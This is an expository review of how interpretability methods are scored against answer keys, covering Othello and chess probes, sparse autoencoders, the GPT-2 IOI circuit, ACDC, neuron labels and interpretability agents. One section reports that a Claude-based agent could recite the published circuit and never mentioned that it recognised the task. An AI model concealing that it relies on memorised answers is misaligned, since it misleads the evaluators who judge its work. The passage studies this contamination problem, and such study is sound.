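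The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably much too low. Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square and describes the scores as lower bounds. The nonlinear colour probe of Nanda and colleagues was right on 98.7% of squares. Against the same floor, that would be about 93% of the headroom, though the comparison is rough because the test games differ. So a probe can recover the colours almost fully, but it needs far more examples than Garg used.

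### When the network does not use the board

A probe can score far above the floor by reading information that the network doesn't use. Hazineh and colleagues trained a series of smaller Othello networks and found that even those with one layer represented the board linearly. Probes on these networks were about as accurate as probes on the first layer of the full eight-layer network, which were right on 91% of squares. But editing the board representation in a one-layer network didn't change its predicted moves in the expected way. In the eight-layer network, edits worked in the middle layers but had no effect in the last two, probably because the network no longer uses the board there, even though probe accuracy was near its peak.

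The network can also predict legal moves without first working out the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the predicted moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the full board was. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors. They suggest that several circuits work in parallel. If so, an answer key that listed "work out the board, then find the legal moves" would describe only one of them.

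The training games matter too. Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues about a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games instead of random ones. When two different openings led to the same position, the network accepted a next move after one opening and rejected the same move after the other. The label is the same in both cases because the rules don't distinguish between them, but this network's predictions depend on how the game reached the position.

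### Nine features out of 180

Othello seemed like an ideal test for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Probes had shown that the network contains a direction for each of the three possible states of each square, 192 in all, and an SAE is supposed to find such directions without labels. In 2024, researchers tested an SAE with 1,024 entries, counting a direction as found if an entry detected the same property with an AUROC above 0.9. Their linear probes met this threshold for 180 of the 192 properties (all except those of the four central squares, which are occupied from the start), while the SAE met it for nine.

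All nine detected whether a square was empty, which can be determined from the list of moves without working out any flips. After other researchers suggested changes, the team tried earlier layers and stopped forcing the SAE's encoder and decoder to share weights, which raised the count to 33 of 180.

The network was also weak. They had trained it on 640,000 games instead of 20 million, and it predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time. Even the linear probes had an error rate of 10%, so judged against Garg's floor, they achieved only about half of the possible improvement. We can't expect an SAE to find a clear representation in a network that hasn't fully formed one. However, another group reported very similar results from SAEs trained on the original Othello-GPT, so the weak network can't be the main explanation.

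One researcher replied that "you don't get to pick the ontology", meaning that the network's categories need not be the ones a person would choose. SAE training also penalises active entries. If each entry described a single square, 64 entries would have to be active in every position. An entry that covers a common group of squares reduces the penalty by replacing several single-square entries. The team had found one that was active when all five squares from F2 to F6 held white discs, and weakly active when the squares from E2 to E6 did. It did not count as a success because the key had no label for a row of five.

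The team answered that a network might contain one set of categories that people understand and another that is alien to them. An SAE might then return many entries that each make sense but miss the human categories altogether. Anyone looking for a particular fact would not find it, even if the other entries were accurate.

Adding the square directions to the activations changes the predicted moves as the rules of Othello require, so these directions are not just a human preference. A tool for finding the features a network uses should ideally find them. The other side replied that if the SAE had merged squares into groups, the board should be recoverable from several entries together.

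### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, introduced two scores that separate these possibilities. They trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and another 500 on a chess model of the same design. An SAE entry counts as active when its value exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. Let G be a list of properties such as "there is a knight on f3". Coverage takes the best single entry for each property and averages the results:

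```
coverage = (1/|G|) × Σ max F1(entry i, property g)
                     g   i
```

Board reconstruction uses all the entries at once. On a set of 1,000 training games, Karvonen and colleagues first listed which properties each entry indicates with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 new games, they predicted that a property held whenever any of its entries was active, and compared the predicted board with the true one:

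```
predicted(g) = 1 if any entry listed for g is active, otherwise 0
reconstruction = average over positions of F1(predicted board, true board)
```

Suppose a property holds in 100 positions and four entries each detect it in a different 25, with no false alarms. Each entry has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1, and the coverage for this property, is 0.4. Together they detect the property in all 100 positions, so reconstruction is perfect.

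| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

This is largely what the reply predicted. The best SAEs contained nearly all of the information about the board, but they spread it over entries that each describe a configuration of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3.

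A scoring error may explain part of the Othello gap. The formula averages over 128 properties, two per square, because the empty state is excluded. Cao and colleagues found that the released code still divides by 192, so a perfect SAE would score only 0.667. If the published 0.52 came from the same code, the corrected figure would be 0.78, much closer to the reconstruction score.

They also found a fault in the public collection of Othello games they used, which came from the same project. Somebody had sorted the games alphabetically and cut the file off at 45 megabytes, so one of the four opening moves begins 10.8% of the games instead of 25%. Every position still has the correct label, but results for individual squares can look lopsided for reasons unrelated to the network.

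These scores are still useful, as they were higher for SAEs with 8,192 entries than for those with 4,096, as one would expect, while the usual measures, which don't use labels, had shown no difference. The scores are less helpful for choosing the best SAE design, since *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no significant differences between five designs. Karvonen and colleagues warn that both scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions". An entry that tracks something absent from the list doesn't raise either score, even if the network depends on it.

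High reconstruction doesn't make the SAE easy to interpret. Finding which entries indicate a disc on D5 took 1,000 games with correct labels. Nobody has such labels for a language model, so a researcher who wanted to know whether the model represented some fact would have to recognise it from scattered entries, each of which describes a combination. The score of nine out of 180 understates what the SAE contained, but it does reflect how hard that information would be to find.

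### How the format of the labels shapes the result

Even the 192 directions may be partly a product of the labels. A probe trained on 64 separate squares with three labels each will return 192 directions whether or not the network stores the board that way. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a different kind of probe on Othello-GPT. It learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each possible content, and a map from the activations to a matrix B. The score for content c on square s is

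```
score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c
```

All squares therefore share the same three content vectors. With 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for contents, this probe also reached 99% accuracy. One content dimension separated empty from occupied squares, and the other separated "mine" from "yours". Edits based on the probe changed the predicted moves with almost no errors.

Lee and colleagues then showed that the ordinary probe directions can be calculated from the new probe, and suggested that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure. The closest match came from a version with 64 dimensions for squares, but that version is guaranteed to be able to match because it has 64 × 2 = 128 directions, as many as an ordinary probe needs. An ordinary probe needs two independent directions for each of the 64 squares, since only the differences between a square's three scores affect the answer.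 The version with 52 dimensions is better evidence. It needs only 104 directions, so the squares evidently share some structure, although the saving is less than a fifth.

Probe accuracy also doesn't fully determine the shape of that structure. Cao and colleagues trained the same kind of probe and found that the angle between content vectors ranged from 105° to 131° across training runs, with no change in accuracy.

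Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, avoid board labels because, they argue, probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't reveal how the squares are arranged relative to one another. Instead, they trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The models were very similar, with up to 99% accuracy in matching them without paired examples. This method removes the choice between colour labels and relative labels. But it can't replace board labels, because two models trained on the same games could also agree about many things other than the board. Researchers still have to compare what the models share with the board to say what it is.

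Researchers can also use board labels to describe individual neurons. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs that just flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is that a neuron is active when a particular diagonal makes a particular move legal.

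They tested the rules by disabling the neurons that matched one such pattern. Away from the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with only 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern made it legal. The neurons evidently do some of what their rules describe, though in most positions the network still gave the move a substantial probability with those neurons disabled.

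Singh and colleagues also compared the squares named in each rule with those that linear probes associate with the neuron, treating the probe results as "a reference ground truth". This check is partly circular. The probes and the trees were both trained using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", so their agreement can't show that these are the right terms for describing a neuron. The 1,135 neurons that the trees explain less well may follow rules in other terms, or rules with more conditions than a depth-four tree allows. Singh and colleagues offer their tool to others for testing whether their methods recover the same structure, but its rules could not confirm a correct explanation of any of those 1,135 neurons.

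Cao and colleagues labelled moves instead of positions. They divided illegal moves into those on an occupied square, those that trap no discs, and those that would be legal only for the other player. A linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. When the probe also had to classify the type of violation, it did worst on moves to occupied squares, which a person would notice first.

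### Chess positions and chess concepts

Chess makes it harder to say what the correct label is. The chess model that Karvonen and colleagues studied learned from 16 million human games in standard notation, which it reads character by character. In "Nf3", which means that a knight moves to f3, the "N" shows that a knight will move and the "f" shows which column it will move to, but its destination square is not settled until the "3". Karvonen and colleagues accept that there is no clear correct board partway through a move. The label could be the old position, the new one or something in between, and a probe whose output differed from it would not necessarily be wrong about the network.

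They therefore measure the board only at the full stop after each move number, where white is always about to move. This also removes the problem of the two codings, because "mine" always means white there. But it leaves most characters without a label, so the scores don't measure what the network does while a move is in progress.

They also leave out pieces that are still on their starting squares. An SAE trained on the first layer of the chess model, where probes find very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.01. When they included the starting squares, the score rose to 0.52. These labels were also correct, but early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so the place in the text is enough to predict where they are.

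Besides piece positions, Karvonen and colleagues listed strategic concepts, based on their own knowledge of chess and on earlier research on AlphaZero, a program trained to win. The table shows F1 scores for five of them. A fork is an attack on several pieces at once, and a pinned piece can't move without exposing its king.

| Concept | Linear probe | Best SAE entry | Best SAE entry, random weights |
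|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The 0.96 for the queen is only slightly higher than the 0.93 scored by an SAE on a network with random weights. Players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on, so an entry that merely tracks the length of the text will score well. The perfect score for check has a different problem, which the comparison with random weights can't reveal. Chess notation puts a plus sign after a move that gives check, so the network could get this right by copying a symbol. A floor calculated from the text, like Garg's, would show how much of the score copying explains.

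The labels for forks and pins may not correspond to anything in the network. Even linear probes, which learn from the correct labels, do poorly on them. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the network doesn't represent these concepts linearly, and say more experiments are needed to find out whether it represents them at all. Until then, an SAE's low score for forks is little evidence against the SAE. A chess teacher would consider forks worth noticing, but the network may not represent them, because it learned to predict the next character of games by players of all strengths, many of whom overlook forks.

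## Using human experts' explanations as the answer key

People chose the labels for forks and pins based on what they consider important in chess. For ordinary language models, researchers often rely on human judgement for the whole answer key, because no program can read a paragraph of English and list what GPT-2 should represent at each word. But a team can study one behaviour closely, work out which components produce it, and publish a description. Others can then test whether a new method finds the same thing.

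One advantage of using experts' explanations is that the networks learned from ordinary text, so a method can't succeed by exploiting the tidy weights of a compiled transformer or traces of strict training. Experts can also test a hypothesis in several ways before they commit to it, and they choose a level of description that other people find useful. Interpretability is supposed to produce statements like "This head copies the name of the person receiving the drink." The drawback is that experts can be wrong, and nothing about how the network was made would reveal the error.

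### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known key of this kind describes how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task that InterpBench copied in simplified form. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that the model preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. They measured this preference by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, which averaged 3.56.

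They found the responsible attention heads using a technique they call path patching. For each sentence, they made a second version with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They then ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced what one head sends directly to the output with what it sends on the second version. A large fall in the logit difference means the head directly supports the right answer. After finding the heads closest to the output, they used the same procedure to find the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input.

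Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head) stood out near the output. At the last word, they attend mostly to "Mary". Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and tested this by passing names directly through the heads' weights. The same name came out among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

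| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | At the last word, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise the score of that name |
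| Negative name mover | Attend to "Mary" but lower the score of that name |
| Backup name mover | Take over when the name movers are switched off |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had compensated, and the team added the eight most influential to the circuit. A search that ablates one component at a time would probably have left them out.

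The team reports gaps in its description. They studied only attention heads, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. They also ran out of time for some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference but failed their hardest completeness test.

### Scoring ACDC against the experts

Conmy and colleagues used this circuit as an answer key in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their method, ACDC, returns connections, but the experts had described groups of heads. So for each pair of groups that the experts had linked, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one with every head in the other. They also included all connections between these heads and the MLPs. The experts hadn't studied the MLPs, so those connections are in the key by convention. The resulting key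 has 1,041 of the model's roughly 33,000 connections.

They did the same for two other published circuits. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. If they had followed the experts' description fully, connections from early layers to a few middle heads would have made up more than half of the answer key, so as a compromise they kept only the connections from the early MLPs. In the docstring task, a small model fills in the right variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

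The table shows the AUROC of ACDC, Head Importance Scoring (HIS) and Subnetwork Probing (SP). The objective was to preserve the model's whole output distribution in the first three columns and to maximise task performance in the last three.

| Task | ACDC | HIS | SP | ACDC, task score | HIS, task score | SP, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
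| Greater-Than | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

ACDC ranks first on all three tasks with one objective and last on two of them with the other. The objective matters because it affects which components a method keeps. For example, the negative name movers are in the answer key, but removing them raises the logit difference, so a method that maximises that difference will discard them. The resulting circuit can do the task better than the model does, so it doesn't describe the model accurately.

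Even ACDC's good results are easy to overstate. In its best-known Greater-Than run, all 68 connections it selected were in the experts' circuit, but that circuit has 262, so precision was perfect and recall was about 26%. The IOI circuit the team displays has nine heads, all among the experts' 26. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, nevertheless reports that ACDC rediscovered "complete circuits" for both tasks. With a much lower threshold, ACDC did find negative name movers, along with several heads that the experts hadn't listed. These unlisted heads count as errors, but the experts may have missed some of them. Conmy and colleagues concede that their "'ground-truth' is not 100% reliable".

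A more serious objection is that the test is circular. ACDC automates the patching that experts do by hand, and for IOI it took its replacement sentences from the same set of three-name sentences that the experts used. Patching misses whatever the original and replacement sentences share, so the experts and ACDC could both miss the same part of the computation, and ACDC would still score high.

The charge is partly right, because ACDC agrees with the experts much better when it removes components as they did. When Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead, ACDC's AUROC on IOI fell from 0.87 to 0.54, barely better than guessing, while that of HIS stayed at 0.79. But zeros also disrupt a network more, which could explain some of the fall. In the main comparison, all three methods used the same replacement sentences, so these can't be the whole reason ACDC beat the other two.

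The answer key also differs from what ACDC would have produced. The experts used attention patterns and the copying test as well as patching, and their circuit contains backup and negative heads that ACDC tends to miss. The high scores are good evidence that ACDC can reproduce much of the experts' patching work faster, but weaker evidence that either ACDC or the experts found everything the model uses.

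A circuit can also contain most of the components that experts identified and still not work, if important connections between them are missing. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tested the smallest circuit found by edge attribution patching that included at least 90% of the components in the experts' IOI circuit. Its faithfulness score was 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than scored 51%.

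### Labels for neurons and features

Experts also label single neurons, usually by looking at the inputs that activate them most. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common way to test such a label is to show people those same inputs and ask whether the label fits. This test can't detect a label that is too broad. If a neuron responds only to golden retrievers, every top image shows a dog, so raters will accept "dogs". In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how well a label describes a neuron across all inputs. Because crowd ratings are noisy, the researchers also use a Bayesian method to combine them, which needs about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

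In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and test an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university class. GPT-4 is given texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short explanation. A second copy is given only the explanation and new texts, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

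The answer key here is the neuron's recorded activity, which is exact. Contractors wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and people preferred the explanations that scored higher. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

Correlation doesn't show whether the label says anything about the neuron's effect on the model. Bills and colleagues therefore also defined an ablation score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones:

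```
                     change in output with predicted activations
ablation score = 1 − -------------------------------------------
                     change in output with the average activation
```

A perfect explanation scores 1, and one no better than the neuron's average scores 0. Because this score takes a lot of compute to calculate, the researchers mostly used the correlation instead.

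In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each, they had a language model write sentences containing words that fit the label, and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron was active for 64% of the words that fit its label (the precision), and 50% of the words that activated it fit the label (the recall). F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons.

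A label can get a perfect correlation and still be half wrong. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random texts mentions it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the score would almost never reveal the mistake. Huang and colleagues would test "2000" and "2001" equally often and find a precision of 0.5.

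Their test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero, so a label that fits only a neuron's strong activations would lose recall for every weak one. They also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between F1 and the original score, but they sampled only labels that had scored at least 0.8, so this is weak evidence about the score in general.

They then tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's output in the way their labels imply. If some neurons represent years, copying their values from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They used the GPT-4 labels and scores to choose neurons for several concepts, such as numbers and places. On most tasks, these neurons were no better than random ones at changing the answer. Neurons chosen by how selectively they responded to the relevant words did much better, so better candidates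 existed. But it still took hundreds of them to change the answer, and no single neuron had the effect its label implied. Some labels may therefore fail because a neuron is the wrong unit to label.

Some of the labels are so vague that someone has to decide what they cover before testing them. One is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". The score depends partly on these decisions, such as which foods count as "pizza and related food items".

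Later work has applied the same approach to the features of sparse autoencoders. EleutherAI, a research group, estimates that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also finds that language models' explanations resemble those that people write. This resemblance is a good reason to let models do the labelling, but it doesn't make either set of explanations correct, because a person and a model that see the same top examples may make the same overly broad guess.

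### Words that people mark as evidence

In text classification, the answer key is often a set of words that people have marked. *ERASER* (2019) collects seven datasets in which annotators marked the passages, called rationales, that support each answer. In a negative film review, for example, an annotator might mark "dull and far too long". Researchers can then score a method that explains a classifier's decision on whether it highlights the same words.

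But the annotators explained why the review is negative, which may not be why the classifier labeled it negative. The classifier might have learned that reviews mentioning a certain director are usually negative. A faithful method would then highlight the director's name and score badly, while a method that always highlighted unflattering adjectives could score well without using any information about the classifier. So agreement with rationales measures plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg would expect. The benchmark therefore measures faithfulness separately from agreement with people, and its creators describe measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

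The planted cues in Zhou and Shah's reviews are closer to ground truth about the network than human rationales are, because only the cues predicted the labels. In a real review, many words are informative, and a classifier can reach the right answer without using any of the words people marked. The rationales are still useful if someone wants a classifier to rely on evidence a person would accept. In that case, poor agreement between the explanation and the rationales may reveal a fault in the classifier rather than in the explanation.

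### When an agent is compared with the experts

Language models can now run interpretability experiments themselves, and researchers have used published circuits to grade them. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), for example, has agents replicate ten well-known results that have "documented ground-truth circuits". Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built such an agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) and examined whether its grades were meaningful.

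Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, receives a circuit's components and must work out what each one does. It can see where a head attends, patch activations, and check which words a component's output makes more likely. After each round of results, it writes several hypotheses and designs new experiments, often using sentences it wrote itself. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then groups components that seem to do the same job. They tested the system on six published analyses.

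| Task | Expert groups | Components | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6 | 18 heads | GPT-2 small |
| IOI | 7 | 14 heads | Pythia-160M |
| Greater-Than | 2 | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | GPT-2 small |
| Completing acronyms | 3 | 8 heads | GPT-2 small |
| Recalling an object's colour | 3 | 27 heads | GPT-2 medium |
| Tracking which object is in which box | 4 | 64 heads | LLaMA-7B |

As the judge, GPT-5 chose the expert description that best matched each of the agent's explanations. Haklay and colleagues also measured how closely the agent's groups overlapped with the experts'. The agent did fairly well but usually fell short of full agreement. A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results and answered in one pass, did about equally well.

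The test scores only the final answer, and choosing from a short list is easier than explaining, so this result doesn't show that the agent's extra experiments are pointless. In Greater-Than, one expert group contains all the MLPs and the other all the attention heads, so a component's type is enough to identify its group. The list also leaves out detail. The agent concluded that head 9.9 in the IOI circuit promotes the person who isn't acting, and that it works for people but not for companies. If GPT-5 matched this to "name mover", the score would be the same whether or not the claim about companies was true.

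Some disagreements pointed to problems with the experts' labels. In Pythia-160M, the experts had called head 2.6 a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. That is far above chance for a passage with many tokens, so the label has some basis, and the experts meant it to describe only the head's role in IOI sentences. But if the answer key contains only "previous-token head", an agent will be graded wrong for reporting that the head attended most to other tokens in the remaining 58%.

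The problem is larger in the box task, where the experts labelled 40 heads as value fetchers. These heads should attend to the object in the box that the question is about and copy its name. Only 12 of the 40 gave the correct object the most attention in more than half of the 500 examples. Head 15.5 did so in 90% of cases and head 14.13 in 2%. Head 24.5 favoured an object from the wrong box 66% of the time. The group may still fetch the right object, but the label doesn't describe many of the individual heads.

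### What the models remembered

The agent may also have recalled the answers from its training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it experimental results or web access. It listed all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads by number, with their functions. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall parts of the circuit, though it wrongly credited the discovery to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

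This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the experiments that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the experts' terms, although the one-pass system once described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Neither system reproduced the circuit perfectly, even though Claude could recite much of it. On the box task, Claude said that it didn't know the circuit but still guessed an algorithm broadly like the published one. The task is so simple that there are few plausible ways to do it, so a reasonable guess can be mistaken for a finding.

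To separate memory from reasoning, they corrupted the evidence. Each experimental result became a mixture of the real result and a randomly shuffled copy:

```
result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result
```

If Claude had relied only on memory, it should have done equally well at every noise level. But accuracy on IOI changed little up to α = 0.7 and then fell substantially for both systems, so Claude wasn't relying only on memory.

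The stable scores at moderate noise are harder to interpret, because Claude could have recovered the pattern by reasoning or filled it in from memory. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary". With α = 0.6, "Mary" keeps at least 0.32, while some random word gets about 0.48. One sentence would be misleading, but over ten sentences the random peak would move around, and Claude could have noticed the consistent peak on the right name. The fall at high noise doesn't rule out memory, because strong misleading evidence could lead a model to abandon an answer it remembers.

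### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't use the experts' descriptions. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They exchange the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) separately from those that determine what it writes (OV), and average the two effects:

```
distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (change from swapping KQ + change from swapping OV)
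```

The change is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's next-word predictions before and after the swap, which is 0 if the predictions are identical. A good grouping should put heads together when the distances between them are small. The silhouette score measures this for each head as (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the head's average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

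The table gives average silhouette scores for random groups, the experts' groups, and the two systems. The last column gives the rank correlation between this score and agreement with the experts. Greater-Than is left out because all its attention heads belong to one group.

| Task | Random | Experts | Agent | One pass | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
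| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The experts' groups beat random ones on every task. This is evidence that the groups capture something about the models, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the descriptions. For object colours, though, the experts' groups are barely coherent, and in the acronym task the best single run of either system scored 0.30, almost twice the experts' score.

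The correlations are positive and significant on four tasks and practically zero for IOI in Pythia-160M, where four of the seven expert groups contain only one head and so give the measure little data. The correlations are also hard to use as validation. They compare the new measure with the expert groups whose reliability is in doubt, so when the two disagree, either could be wrong.

Swapping also has limits. Two heads that hardly affect the task could be swapped with little effect even if they do different things. Two heads with the same function might not be interchangeable if they are in distant layers, because they receive their inputs in different forms. A coherent group can also have a false description. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept, useful for choosing the most coherent of several runs.

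### Four different faults

An answer key written by experts can contain wrong labels, leave out correct ones, or include labels that hold only for some inputs. The key may also have been in the tested model's training data. These faults need different remedies.

The docstring circuit had both wrong and missing labels. Its discoverers listed heads 0.2 and 0.4, which did not matter on the task's prompts, so Conmy and colleagues left them out of the key. The discoverers also missed head 1.0 at first. They added it later because it improved the circuit's performance, and ACDC then showed where it belonged. Against the original list, a method would have lost credit for omitting the two irrelevant heads and for including the useful one. Experimenters can find wrong labels by testing the listed components, but they have to search outside the list to find missing ones. If they use ACDC for that search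 and add what it finds to the key, the key becomes more complete but also more favourable to ACDC.

Labels that hold only for some inputs can stay in the answer key. The IOI circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating the other name as well would confuse the model. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. GPT-2 small then preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect, so the longer text alone wasn't the cause. The result supports their explanation, but the circuit also did something their description didn't cover, because the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" too. The key would be more useful if it included the kind of sentence each label applies to and how often the label holds, as with the 42% for head 2.6.

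Correcting the labels doesn't help if the model has memorised them. Memorisation may even affect a famous and accurate answer key the most, because more of the training data will repeat it. Researchers need circuits whose explanations aren't in the model's training data.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) use 84 networks from InterpBench, leaving out its two IOI networks. For these 84, the source program shows what each of the 163 circuit components should do. People still wrote the descriptions, but they could check them against the program. Each component also has one of five general labels, such as "aggregator" for a component that combines information from several positions. The best of four language models chose the right label 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always choosing the most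 common one. Written explanations were harder, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

Two language models graded those explanations, and the lower grade counted. On a sample of 17 components, their grades agreed well with those of two people (Cohen's kappa was 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This makes the grading more trustworthy than a single judge's opinion.

A model is less likely to remember the answers for these circuits, but it still could. The frac_prevs program, for instance, has been a standard example since Tracr introduced it. Using InterpBench also means going back to small artificial networks, which expert keys were supposed to avoid. Khan and colleagues therefore tried their agent on a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of ten components correctly. They acknowledge that the model could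 have remembered the answer for that circuit.

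## Judging explanations by intervention instead of an answer key

A circuit is a claim about a particular network, so researchers can test it by running experiments on that network. If 26 attention heads produce GPT-2's answers on some task, GPT-2 should still give those answers when everything else is removed. If its answers change, the claim is wrong or incomplete, even if an expert finds it convincing.

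The case for doing without an answer key is strong. An intervention test needs no labels, so it works on ordinary language models, including ones nobody understands yet. A circuit can pass even if its parts match no category a person would have thought of, and nobody can pass the test by remembering a published result. The test also compares the circuit with what the network does, including its mistakes, rather than with the correct answers to the task.

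Most answer keys already depend on interventions. A compiled program becomes a list of connections only after someone chooses an ablation. InterpBench checked its circuits by swapping activations, and experts found the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit by patching. If interventions determine what goes into the key, researchers might reasonably use them to judge the circuit directly.

Researchers can't simply remove a component, because later layers need numbers from every component. They have to replace its output with other numbers.

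### What the score measures

For each prompt x, Geng and colleagues' main faithfulness score compares the full model's probability distribution, p_M, with the distribution p_S produced by the circuit S when everything outside S is ablated.

```
faithfulness(S) = − average over x of KL( p_M(x) ‖ p_S(x) )

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / q(y) )
            y
```

The sum runs over all possible answers y. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. A circuit that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a KL divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04, so its score on this prompt is −0.04. A circuit that gives both names 0.5 scores −0.37, which is further from the best possible score of 0.

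The usual replacements for a component's output are zero, its average, and its value on another prompt (resampling), and they have different effects. Suppose a component outputs 5 when the answer is "Mary" and 3 when it is "John", and later layers predict that a name comes next whenever the output is near 4. Replacing the output with its mean, 4, removes the information about which name is right but keeps the information that a name comes next. Replacing it with zero removes both. Resampling also keeps the information that a name comes next, but it may supply a 3 when the right answer is "Mary", which gives later layers false information about the name instead of just removing it.

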